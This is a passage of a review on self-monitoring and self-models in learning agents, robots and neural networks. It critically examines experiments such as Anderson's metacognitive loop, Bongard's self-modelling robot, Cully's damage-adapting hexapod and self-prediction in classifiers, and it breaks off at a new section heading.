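The ordinary Q-learner did worse after larger changes (R = −0.85 between its score and the degree of the change). Anderson and colleagues then added the simplest monitor they could think of, which discards the Q-table after three unexpected rewards in a row. Its score relative to the ordinary learner rose with the degree of the change (R = 0.79). This second correlation partly follows from the first, because a learner that always starts again from nothing does about equally well after every change, so its relative advantage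 grows as the ordinary learner's score falls.

After small changes, the simple monitor did worse than no monitor. When the rewards changed from [19, 21] to [21, 19], it discarded a table that was still nearly right, and the agent had to relearn it. The monitor was also slow to react to some large changes. After a reward turned into a penalty, the agent would visit that corner about twice and then avoid it, so the third surprise needed to trigger a response took a long time to occur.

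A more sensitive monitor, which used all three expectations, reacted faster to large changes but also to ordinary fluctuations, and in some runs it went through three or four policies. Anderson and colleagues therefore kept the sensitive detector and tried a milder repair, raising the share of random moves from 5% to 80%. In one version the share stayed at 80% for 2,000 turns, and in another it fell steadily to 5% over the same period.

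| Learner | Repair after three violations | Score over all 10,000 turns | Score over last 2,000 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Q-learner | none | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | discard the table | 0.545 | not reported |
| Sensitive monitor | discard the table | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive detector, fading exploration | more random moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sensitive detector, steady exploration | more random moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
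| "Sophisticated" monitor | depends on the violations | 0.567 | not reported |

The ranking depends on how long the experiment runs. The learner with steady exploration finished at 0.70, well above the standard learner, but had the lowest overall score because its random moves lowered its score so much at first. Over the first 8,000 turns it averaged about 0.46, against 0.51 for the standard learner. If both had kept up their final rates, the exploring learner would have caught up overall about 2,000 turns after the experiment ended.

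The sophisticated monitor scores each violation by how serious it looks. If three violations total more than 7 points, it discards the table and the agent starts again. Otherwise it raises the share of random moves by a tenth of the total and lets the increase fade over 2,000 turns. A reward that drops from 25 to 5 scores 3 points, so three such drops total 9 and the agent starts again. A drop from 21 to 19 scores 1, so three total only 3 and the share of random moves rises by 0.3. Long waits and low averages always score 2, so an agent whose first three violations are all of these kinds totals 6 and keeps its table, however much the world has changed. This monitor did worse than the sensitive one after some of the largest changes, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the agent having seen only part of what had changed.

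Its overall score of 0.567 is 7% better than the standard learner's. This modest gain probably overstates the monitor's benefit, because Anderson and colleagues designed this version after seeing how the others performed on the same kinds of change. They also give no margin of error for the averages. They say it matched or beat the standard learner in all cases, but Haidarian and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, later mention some under-performance after mid-range changes.

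The experiment also lacks a full equal-budget comparison. Every learner had the same number of turns, but none restarted or explored on a fixed schedule, for instance by making extra random moves for 2,000 turns in every 10,000 whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Anderson and colleagues concede that the monitor was helpful here but not necessary, because a learner that never stops exploring will eventually find any change. They expect monitoring to matter more where exploration is dangerous or where a system stops learning once it is in use, but the grid experiment did not test this. They also found that two other learning algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, coped with the changes about as well as unmonitored Q-learning, so they inferred that a monitor would help them as much.

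### When monitoring pays

A monitor can miss a change, raise a false alarm, or detect a real change and respond badly. Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition. Over some period, let D be the number of true detections, V the average value of responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average cost of an unnecessary repair. Monitoring improves performance if

D·V > F·I.

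V is the area between the learner's performance curves with and without the repair. It is large when a change does a lot of damage and the learner would take a long time to recover unaided. It can also be negative. When [19, 21] became [21, 19], the simple monitor detected a real change, so its loss came from a bad repair, not a false alarm.

The rewards in the grid had no noise, which made changes easy to detect. Suppose an agent collects about 1,400 rewards in 10,000 turns, the world changes once in that time, and discarding the table at the right moment gains five times what an unnecessary discard loses, so D·V = 5I. If a random 5% of rewards differ from what the agent expects, three surprises in a row happen by chance about once in 8,400 rewards. The monitor then raises 0.17 false alarms on average and clearly helps. If 20% of rewards differ, three in a row happen about once in 155 rewards.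 The monitor then raises about nine false alarms, losing 9I, and the agent would do better without it.

A stricter rule can reverse the answer again. If the agent waits for four surprises in a row, false alarms fall to about 1.8 and monitoring pays once more, although every true detection comes at least one reward later. The agent could also store the usual spread of each reward instead of a single value, as Anderson and colleagues suggest for noisy worlds. (A similar break-even rule applies to language models that revise their own answers.)

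The condition leaves out the resources that monitoring uses. To include them, Anderson and colleagues divide performance by resources and multiply by the relative value of the two. But that value is the same for both systems, so it can't change which one scores higher. Subtracting the cost of resources from the value of performance works better. In their example, a plain system produces 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resources, and a monitored one produces 2 units from 10. If performance is worth $1.00 a unit and resources cost $0.10 a unit, the plain system nets $0.90 and the monitored one $1.00. This hardly matters in the grid, because the loop needs almost no extra computation.

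### Self-model or change detector?

The stored expectations make a very limited self-model. The size of the reward in a corner describes only the grid. The time between rewards and the average reward per turn also depend on the agent's policy, so they describe the agent too, but they don't show which of its estimates are wrong. An ordinary change detector that monitored the environment might work as well.

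Anderson and colleagues think a system should monitor its own performance as well as the world. The world is too large to model in full, and nobody knows in advance which parts will matter. A system has few performance measures, and any harmful change will show up in them. Even in their 64-square grid, a detector that tracked the reward for each of 4 actions in each square would need 256 averages.

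They acknowledge that this economical approach has a drawback. If the penalty in the corner that the agent avoids became a reward of 50, the agent's usual rewards would still arrive on time and none of its expectations would fail. It would therefore carry on as before and miss the new reward.

Change detection is a mature field. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) addresses the "bandit" problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It combines an ordinary learner with a detector that restarts it when the rewards seem to have changed. This is close to what the simple monitor does, though the paper doesn't mention metacognition. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, extend the idea to worlds where actions also lead from one state to another. At regular intervals, their program sets the learner aside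 for an episode and acts at random. It uses these episodes only to test whether the average rewards or the effects of actions have changed, and it restarts the learner if they have. Random probing covers the blind spot in the corner, but the program loses reward while probing.

Gerogiannis and colleagues compare DARLING with MASTER, an algorithm from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) that is more like the metacognitive loop. MASTER tests whether the learner is doing worse than theory guarantees for an unchanging world, and restarts it if so. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that these tests could not trigger a restart in fewer than about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, and they also report an error in the proof behind the method. In their experiments, DARLING beat MASTER and every other method they tried. This gives only limited support for monitoring the world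 directly, because MASTER's problem is its extremely cautious threshold, whereas the monitors in the grid could react after three surprises.

The two approaches can also be hard to distinguish. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) presents a controller whose output, under ideal control, contains only unpredictable noise. Any larger variation suggests that something has changed. The paper treats this as change detection, but the detector compares the controller's own results with those expected when the controller is working properly, which Anderson and colleagues would call monitoring performance.

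A failed expectation can also trigger more than a restart. Haidarian and colleagues describe a program for Bolo, a tank game, that expected its tank to survive. It had no plan for hostile gun emplacements, and the first one it met destroyed the tank. The program compared its failures with earlier successes and found that only emplacements with intact armour had destroyed it. It knew of no action that reduces armour, so it ranked its actions by how likely they seemed to work, tried them in turn, and discovered that firing reduces armour. Restarting would not have explained the loss. The self-model started the search, but the missing knowledge was about emplacements and guns, so the program solved the problem by improving its world model. The account does not compare its scores with those of a program that simply tried new actions whenever it lost.

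### Learners that monitor their own learning

The agent in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) monitors its own learning process, whereas the grid-world monitor tracks rewards. It predicts future reward and measures how much its prediction errors vary. If the variance is below its recent average, a number called "meta-trust" rises by 0.02. Otherwise it falls by 0.05. Low trust reduces the learning rate, so the agent learns more slowly while its prediction errors vary widely and speeds up again as they settle.

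The first version of the paper tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with rewards corrupted with probability 0.5. All the learners used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and each ran with five different random seeds.

| Learner | Mean final return | Standard deviation | Late failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base PPO | −6.30 | 6.21 | 4 of 5 |
| Scheduled learning rate | 13.41 | 29.01 | 2 of 5 |
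| Adaptive learning rate | 29.50 | 57.02 | 2 of 5 |
| Monitor that can't regain trust | −43.91 | 113.13 | 3 of 5 |
| Full monitor | 61.59 | 104.72 | 1 of 5 |

The full monitor's mean is more than double that of the best baseline, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it halved the rate of late failures, though this was a drop from two failed runs to one. The difference in means is 32, with a standard error of about 53, so it could easily be due to chance. The full monitor's worst run also scored lower than the adaptive baseline's (−26 against −7).

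In a second comparison, by contrast, the learner without the monitor did better under steady noise, averaging 127 against 89 for the learner with it. When the corruption rose from 20% to 60% during training, the averages were 19 without the monitor and 21 with it, and the worst run scored about −42 without it and about zero with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the monitor protects against worsening conditions but somewhat lowers performance in steady ones. That would fit the steady-noise result, since there is no change to detect and every slowdown is a false alarm. With five runs per learner, though, the pattern is only suggestive.

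Their explanation of why trust should fall faster than it rises is also doubtful. They report that a symmetric rule, with steps of 0.03 in both directions, left trust stuck near zero. But when good and bad signals are equally common, the symmetric rule keeps trust steady on average, while the asymmetric one lowers it by an average of 0.015 per update. Under the asymmetric rule, trust stays level only if about 71% of signals are good. The benefit may therefore come largely from a lower learning rate. Giving an unmonitored learner the sequence of learning rates from another run of the monitored one would test this. If the unmonitored learner did equally well, self-monitoring would have contributed nothing beyond a good learning-rate schedule.

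The choice of baseline matters just as much when the fault is in the agent's own body. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a running average of its reward and adjusts itself when the average drops or stops improving. In tests on HalfCheetah with altered motor strength, the paper measures improvement over a frozen controller, which cannot adapt at all. Beating that baseline could show that adapting helps without showing that the reward monitor triggered adjustments at good times.

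Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, came much closer to an equal-budget comparison. Xie's agent lived on a ring with food and predators and had three self-monitoring modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and surprise, another predicted its internal states five steps ahead, and a third adjusted how heavily it discounted future rewards. The controls included an agent with no modules, a larger version of that agent with about as many parameters as the monitored one, and an agent whose modules trained on random targets. Each condition had 20 runs. Some of the worlds had poisonous food, noisy senses and predators that alternated between aggressive and passive.

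The modules gave no statistically significant benefit in any of these worlds, and the parameter-matched and random-target controls did equally well. The modules' outputs had settled to nearly constant values (the confidence estimate varied by less than 0.006). The agent had learned to ignore these outputs, and its choices barely changed when Xie altered them.

Xie then rebuilt the agent so that the modules fed directly into its decisions. Low confidence increased exploration, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the agent used its predicted internal states to choose actions. In the changing world, this version did better than the one with ignored modules, though not quite significantly (d = 0.62, p = 0.06, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Its advantage over the agent with no self-monitoring was only d = 0.15 (p = 0.67), and the larger agent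 without modules performed comparably. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a small benefit. But the improvement from rebuilding may have come mostly from undoing the harm of useless modules, and a researcher who compared only the two monitored versions would have credited it to self-monitoring.

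## Experiments with robots that model their own bodies

A robot can tell from a falling reward that something is wrong, but not necessarily which leg has broken. A robot with a model of its body can try to identify the broken leg and plan around the damage, while one without a model can still search for a new way to walk without knowing what broke. Robots of both kinds have recovered from losing part of a leg after about 20 test movements or fewer.

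### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Science* a four-legged robot whose software did not specify how its parts fitted together. The robot had eight motorised joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. The software included a physics simulator and limited the possible bodies to arrangements of eight limbs in a plane. The robot had to find the arrangement that explained the tilt readings.

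The robot first makes a random movement and records how its body tilts. The software then searches for 15 candidate bodies that tilt in roughly the same way when they make that movement in simulation. Very different bodies can fit a single reading, so the software next looks for the movement for which the 15 candidates' tilts differ most. The robot performs it, and the software revises the candidates to fit the new reading as well. After 16 cycles, the software takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a sequence of joint angles that moves that body forward. The robot then uses that sequence to walk.

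Choosing movements on which the candidate models disagree saves trials, because many movements reveal little about which model is right. Suppose one model has a complete right leg and another has only the upper half. If the robot lifts that leg, both models may predict about the same tilt. If it puts weight on the leg, the first predicts that the body stays level and the second that it tips.

Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two others that chose movements at random. One made all its movements before fitting the models, while the other alternated between moving and fitting. The team ran each method 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after the lower part of the right leg had come off. Each run used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 to 300,000 simulations.

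| Result | Random, then fit | Random, alternating | Chosen by disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact: correct arrangement found | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Intact: mean model error | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Damaged: mean error in length of broken leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |
| Damaged: standard deviation of that error | 2.98 cm | 3.22 cm | 0.55 cm |

The success counts are weak evidence by themselves. The difference between 13 and 8 successes in 30 could easily be chance (p is about 0.2), and even the best method usually inferred the wrong arrangement. The results after damage are much stronger evidence, since the difference between 4.55 and 2.17 cm is about four standard errors. The broken leg was 9.7 cm long, so the best method's average error was 22% of the leg's length and the alternating method's was 47%.

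A robot can't compare its model with its true shape, so it needs another way to judge the model. Runs in which the candidate models agreed with one another tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was moderate (0.425). Bongard and his colleagues picked the run with the most agreement and used its best model to plan 30 gaits. On the real robot, these gaits produced clear forward motion, while 30 random behaviours did not. The researchers also used this model as the starting point for every run after the damage.

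These comparisons don't test whether a robot needs a self-model, because all three methods build one and differ only in how they gather data. A method without a self-model would have used its 16 movements to try out gaits. Bongard and his colleagues dismissed that approach, saying that physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of tests. They used an example gait to show that the robot could walk again, so the figures after damage measure how accurately the robot modeled its leg, not how well it walked.

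The test was also easier than it sounds. The damage was a shortened limb, and afterward the software kept the arrangement of limbs it had already inferred and varied only their lengths, so its hypotheses already included the right kind of explanation. If a motor had jammed instead, the software could only have searched for the leg lengths that best imitated a jammed motor. It might still have found a usable gait that way, much as the agent with the miswired sensor recovered by attributing the fault to its motor, but its diagnosis would have been false.

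### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot that prepares in advance can adapt by trial and error in far fewer than hundreds of tests. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large stock of gaits before it was damaged. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait. That leaves far too many possible gaits to search on the physical robot, so they did most of the search in a simulation of the intact robot.

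The result is a map with one cell for each type of gait. A type is defined by the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground, measured in steps of a quarter, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program starts with random gaits. It then repeatedly copies a gait from the map, changes it at random, simulates it, and stores it in the matching cell if it is faster than the gait already there. After 40 million simulated gaits and about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits, each the fastest found of its type.

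If the robot's speed later drops by a preset amount, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. The program then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, leaving out a tiny allowance for noise, the correction is

new prediction = map's prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where k is 1 for the tested gait and falls toward 0 for gaits that are less like it. Suppose the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the damaged robot manages only 0.10. For a gait that differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for an extra quarter of the time, k is about 0.75, so its predicted speed falls by 0.15. If one leg goes from never touching the ground to always touching it, k is about 0.06 and the prediction falls by only 0.01. One bad trial therefore counts against a whole family of gaits and leaves distant families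 almost untouched.

The robot adds a bonus of up to 0.05 to the corrected predictions for gaits whose speed is still uncertain, then tries the gait with the highest total. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. Cully and colleagues ran this on the real robot 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

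| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median speed of gait found (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

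A fixed gait is a weak baseline, and Cully and colleagues learned more by testing versions of their own method with parts removed. They ran each version 480 times in simulation, removing each of the robot's six legs in turn.

| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Guided search of the map, ignoring its predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
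| Step-by-step improvement within the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Guided search without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Step-by-step improvement without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Picking gaits from the map at random achieved about three quarters of the full method's advantage over the best search without a map. Most of the benefit therefore came from preparing the map, and the choice of trials added the rest. All the methods had the same number of walking trials, but those without a map did not benefit from the 40 million simulations. The comparison is fair for a robot with plenty of computing time before its mission and very little time after an accident, but it doesn't show that the method uses computation efficiently overall.

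The map also limits recovery. Cully and colleagues built another map for an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, and tested the arm with 14 combinations of jammed and misaligned joints, 15 times each. With 12 of the combinations, the arm reached the bin every time, usually in under 30 seconds. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the map lacked the poses that would have worked. The map stored only one pose for each gripper position, favouring poses in which all the joints bend by similar amounts, but an arm with certain joints jammed has to bend the others very unevenly.

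### Is the map a self-model?

Cully and colleagues correctly describe their method as recovery without self-diagnosis, since the robot never works out which leg is missing. But the map still counts as a self-model, because it predicts how fast the robot will walk with each gait and comes from a simulation of the robot's body with the correct weights and joints. Cully and colleagues suggest that a robot could discover the simulator for itself, and cite the four-legged robot of 2006 as an example.

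Both robots use a body model, so comparing them does not show the difference between having a self-model and having none. The six-legged robot uses its model before the damage and never updates it; after the damage, it updates only its predictions of performance. Its results are good evidence that a robot can recover without an accurate model of its damaged body. They provide little evidence about whether it could recover without ever having had a model of its intact body, though the failure of the searches without a map suggests that it would at least need much longer.

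An engineer could sometimes infer the injury from the updated map. After the robot lost its middle left leg, most of the gaits that still had high predicted performance hardly used that leg. The software only has to distinguish gaits that still work from gaits that don't, and doesn't need to identify the injury. This fits the mathematical result that an agent's memory must track the differences that change its best action and can ignore the rest.

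Adapting without identifying the cause of a problem can be an advantage. In further simulations, Cully and colleagues tested the robot on slopes, using a map built on flat ground. With a leg missing and a slope of up to 10 degrees in either direction, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials. Software that can account for tilt readings only by changing the limb lengths in its model of the robot might well mistake a slope for an injury. The map method corrects its predictions in the same way whether the leg or the ground has changed.

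The method depends on the body having more than one way to do its task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a related method, reset-free trial and error, that relies on some of the intact robot's good behaviours still working after damage. It notes that this holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A six-legged robot can walk on four legs, but a simple arm with one jammed joint may have no stored movement that still reaches its target.

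### When a learned model beats learning by trial

Both robots relied on physics simulators that people had written. Researchers later tried to have robots learn the body model from data alone. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), a Columbia University press release, describes a four-jointed arm that Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson built. The arm made about 1,000 random movements, and a neural network learned from them to simulate the arm. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm.

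The arm then used the model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it had to carry out the whole plan without feedback. The model was the same in both cases, so feedback made up for its errors. This complicates any test of recovery, because an arm that succeeds with feedback may have a good model or a bad one. Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced one part of the arm with a deformed one, and the robot detected the change, retrained its model and went back to work. Evarts reports "little loss of performance" but gives no success rate and no comparison with an arm that used feedback alone.

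In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared learning with and without a self-model in six simulated robots of increasing complexity, measured by the number of independent ways each can move. One learner trained its walking policy directly on the robot's recorded experience. The other used the same amount of experience to train a model of the robot, then practised walking inside the model. With 1,000 recorded steps, the advantage of the self-model grew almost linearly with the robot's complexity (R² = 0.90).

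They interpret this to mean that complexity explains 90% of the improvement, but six robots are too few to support that claim. The robots also differ in shape and balance, and any property that increases along the same series would correlate just as well with the improvement. The measure is also unstable because it expresses the self-model's performance as a percentage of the rival's. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report an improvement of 3,000% on a real four-legged robot with 12 motors and 6,000 recorded steps. The robot with the self-model walked, but the one without it never managed to walk forward, so the percentage comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

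The learners had equal amounts of data but not equal computation, because the one with the model could practise indefinitely without moving. This is an advantage for a machine whose movements are slow or risky. The model could also be reused. After learning to walk inside it, the simulated robot learned to jump without collecting new data, whereas a policy trained only for walking would not have helped much. None of these robots was damaged, but the results bear on recovery because the self-model helped most when data were scarce, and a newly damaged robot has very little experience of its altered body.

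### Body models learned from cameras

A model that predicts only the gripper's position can't predict whether the elbow will hit a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to represent the whole shape of an arm. Given the joint angles and any point in space, the network estimates how far that point is from the robot's surface. Five depth cameras recorded the real arm in 7,888 random poses for training data. In simulation, the program planned routes for the arm around an obstacle, and 92 of the 95 routes it classified as safe were free of collisions.

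The program can use this model to diagnose changes in the arm. It first compares the arm's observed shape with the predicted shape. A much larger mismatch than before means that something has changed. The program then searches for the joint angles that best fit the camera images. If one of these angles stays the same whatever the command, the motor at that joint has failed. If all the angles match the commands but the observed shape still differs from the prediction, the body itself has changed.

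Chen and colleagues tested this by unplugging a motor, so that its joint stayed at 90 degrees, and by attaching a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The program identified each change from a single observation of the arm. It then retrained its model with 50 new observations, compared with about 7,100 for the original training. Retraining took 8.13 minutes on average. Collecting the observations would add nearly 7 minutes at the original rate of 8 seconds per pose.

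The diagnosis works partly because Chen and colleagues assumed only two possible causes, a failed motor or a changed shape. They left combinations of the two for later work. They measured recovery by how well the model matched the arm's new shape. They did not compare the damaged arm's performance on a task with that of an arm without a self-model.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. Their network predicts the robot's outline in the image and learns the three-dimensional shape from many such outlines. To simulate damage, they gave the arm a bent link and continued training with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. The prediction error fell as training went on. The largest set is as big as the one used to train and validate the original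 model, so with that many images the robot is close to learning its body afresh. The small sets are more interesting, and the natural control for them is a new network trained on the same 10 or 100 images. If the old model did no better than the new one, knowledge of the intact body would have contributed nothing to the repair.

Both studies also compare the self-model with weak baselines. For predicting the arm's shape, the baselines are a randomly chosen past observation and the past observation with the most similar joint angles. A controller that tracks the gripper and keeps moving it toward the target would be a stronger baseline for recovery from damage, since it might cope with a slightly bent link without detecting the bend. Cully and colleagues left such visual feedback out of their arm experiment because it would have compensated for some of the damage and made their method's contribution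 hard to measure.

### Many bodies and one hidden variable

Another approach is to simulate many versions of a robot, with different loads, leg lengths and motor strengths, and train one controller to operate all of them. In a common design, one network compresses the known properties of each simulated body into a short list of numbers, the hidden variable, which the controller receives as an extra input. These properties aren't directly available on a real robot, so another network learns to estimate the list from recent commands and sensor readings. If a motor weakens, the estimate changes and the controller adjusts its commands, without special test movements or retraining.

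The hidden variable is a self-model, but it is hard to interpret because its numbers have no fixed meaning. A heavy load and a weak motor may produce the same estimate if they require the same commands. The approach also depends on what the training included. A detached leg may be so far outside the training that the estimate is meaningless. Preparing for such cases is laborious. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, point to a recent method for four-legged robots with broken legs that has to model thousands of damage states.

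Avtges and colleagues' own robot avoids some of this work because of its material. It is a soft wrist that moves by twisting cylinders of plastic lattice, and it estimates the forces on it from how far it has bent. Cutting a strut changes the force that corresponds to a given bend, so the wrist's estimates become wrong. They list 54 places where a cylinder can be cut or melted, and assume that a cylinder stops working after more than three injuries, which still leaves over 26,000 combinations. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders, which covers only a small fraction of those combinations.

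From these data, one network learns to compress any combination of injuries into three numbers, and another learns to predict forces from those numbers and the wrist's current bend. The program then picks a set of well-separated points in the space of compressed injuries, each representing a different state of damage. After a new injury, it predicts the force for each point and finds the weighted mixture of these predictions that best fits a few seconds of measurements. Only the mixture weights change during this step, while both networks stay fixed.

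Avtges and colleagues report that this cuts the error in predicted force by 90%, and that in the best cases the wrist traces a contour by touch as well as it did before the damage. It also adapts after someone glues a cut strut back together, because a repair is another change in how the material responds. But the mixture need not match any real pattern of cuts, so the wrist can recover without producing a diagnosis that would help a technician. The wrist also needs a force sensor or an object of known weight to find the mixture, so a remote robot would have to carry one or the other.

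### Which damage favours a body model

An updated body model is most useful when none of the robot's existing behaviours works but the model can represent the damage. The two hardest injuries to Cully and colleagues' arm seem to be such cases. A planner given the jammed joints and their angles could have searched for uneven poses that the map had left out. However, the four-legged robot could represent a short leg after its accident but not a jammed motor, and Chen and colleagues' program could not handle a jammed motor and a changed shape together. The severity of the damage matters less than whether the robot's hypotheses, or its stock of behaviours, already cover it. The six-legged robot recovered from losing two legs because its map contained gaits that used the other four.

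Lasting damage also favours a body model if the robot has many different tasks to do. Suppose the robot needs m movements to update the model and can then plan every new task in simulation, while trial and error takes t movements for each task. The model takes fewer movements overall once the number of tasks exceeds m/t, so a robot that only has to limp home should probably just try some gaits. With the 50 observations that Chen and colleagues' arm needed and the 8 trials that the six-legged robot needed, the model would take fewer movements from the seventh task. Those numbers come from different machines, so they only illustrate the trade-off, and trial and error would do better if its corrections carried over from one task to the next.

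Sometimes a damaged robot needs more than a new behaviour. If a person is going to repair it, a diagnosis such as "the second motor is broken" is more useful than a gait that compensates for the damage. If the damage affects how the robot senses force, as with the soft wrist, the robot needs to correct its predictions of force, and Avtges and colleagues point out that methods which only adjust behaviour can't do this.

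These comparisons use results from different robots. Cully and colleagues say their method outperforms earlier ones for damage recovery, and they cite the 2006 robot among those, but none of the five alternatives they ran builds a model of the damaged body. A direct test would give both approaches the same robot, the same simulator and the same number of movements, and would include both injuries outside the map and injuries outside the model's hypotheses.

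Such a test should also count falls, because the robot can fall while it is updating its model. A fall in simulation breaks nothing, but the robot has to make real movements to update the model before planning with it. The 2006 method chooses the movement for which the candidate body models' predictions differ most. If some candidates predict that the robot will stay upright and others that it will tip over, that movement is very informative but may also break another leg.

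## Experiments with neural networks that model their own internal states

A robot's body model predicts how its limbs will move. Neural networks can also learn to predict what happens inside themselves, such as the current values of their units or the effect of switching some units off. A researcher can remove this self-model from a trained network, leave everything else in place, and measure what gets worse, which is harder to do with a robot.

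### Self-prediction as an extra training task

A classifier passes an input, such as a photo, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer turns the final list into a score for each class. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, widened the last layer of several classifiers so that it also guessed the activations of a hidden layer. (A journal version followed in 2026.) Training then minimised

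L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·‖â − a‖²

where L_c is the usual classification loss, a is the list of n activations, and â is the network's guess at them. The weight w_s sets how much self-prediction counts relative to classification.

Training can reduce the second term by improving the guess or by making the activations easier to guess. Premakumar and colleagues expected training to work partly by making the activations easier to guess, so they predicted that self-predicting networks would become simpler. They tested this with two measures of complexity, after removing the extra outputs so that all the networks had the same structure.

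One measure was the spread of the weights in the last layer, since a weight close to zero has little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which indicates roughly how many parameters matter. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings near the trained network whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then λ = 1, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. If w₂ has no effect and the loss is w₁², then λ = 1/2, and the volume becomes only 10 times smaller.

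| Task | Spread of last-layer weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | lower | lower, and usually lower still with a larger w_s | almost unchanged |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | lower, with no steady trend as w_s grew | lower, and lower still with a larger w_s | no improvement |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | lower, and lower still with a larger w_s | lower, and lower still with a larger w_s | slightly higher |

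Each result is an average of ten runs, except those for the two smallest digit networks, which often failed to learn the digits when self-prediction had a very large weight.

The spread of weights is weak evidence of simplicity by itself. Halving every weight and bias in the last layer halves the spread but doesn't change the network's answers, because the same class still has the highest score. The RLCT has a better theoretical basis, but for networks like these it can only be estimated. Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by sampling parameter settings around the trained ones, and tuned the sampler partly by judging whether its loss curves looked right. Still, the estimate fell on all three tasks, so the drop is less likely to be an accident of tuning.

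These experiments show that the networks were simpler, but not that they were more robust. Premakumar and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples from the same datasets and did not add noise, change the conditions or damage the networks. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post by members of the team, suggests that self-modelling might make systems more robust, but does not test this.

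It is also unclear whether self-prediction has a special effect or whether other extra training pressure would do the same. The post addresses two versions of this doubt, the first being that the network might simply copy the activations, which the last layer already receives as input. Let W be the matrix that turns activations into guesses. Copying each activation directly would make W the identity matrix, I, and the post reports that W moves toward I without reaching it. That doesn't rule out copying, because W only has to behave like I on activations that actually occur. For example, if two units always have equal values, W can produce the average of the two as its guess for each, which is always correct even though W isn't I.

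The other doubt is that self-prediction might amount to weight decay, a standard method that pulls all weights toward zero. The post compares their gradients for W. Self-prediction gives 2(W − I)AAᵀ, where A holds the activations, while weight decay of strength λ gives 2λW. The two differ because the first depends on the data and pulls W toward copying the activations. However, W belongs to the extra outputs that the team removed before measuring complexity, and the calculation treats A as fixed, so the calculation can't explain why the rest of the network became simpler. A better test would compare self-prediction with well-tuned weight decay and with an extra task of guessing arbitrary numbers, like the random-target control in Xie's experiment.

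Nothing else in these classifiers uses the guesses, whereas agents with an "attention schema", a model of their own attention, use it to act. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to catch a moving object by following it with a spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task when it had an input describing the state of the spotlight, and did much worse without that input. According to a summary by Premakumar and colleagues, later work found modest gains for agents working alone and much larger ones when several had to cooperate. An agent plausibly steers its attention better when it has information about where that attention is, but this doesn't show that the schema would help it recover from an unfamiliar change.

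### A self-model that was not needed at run time

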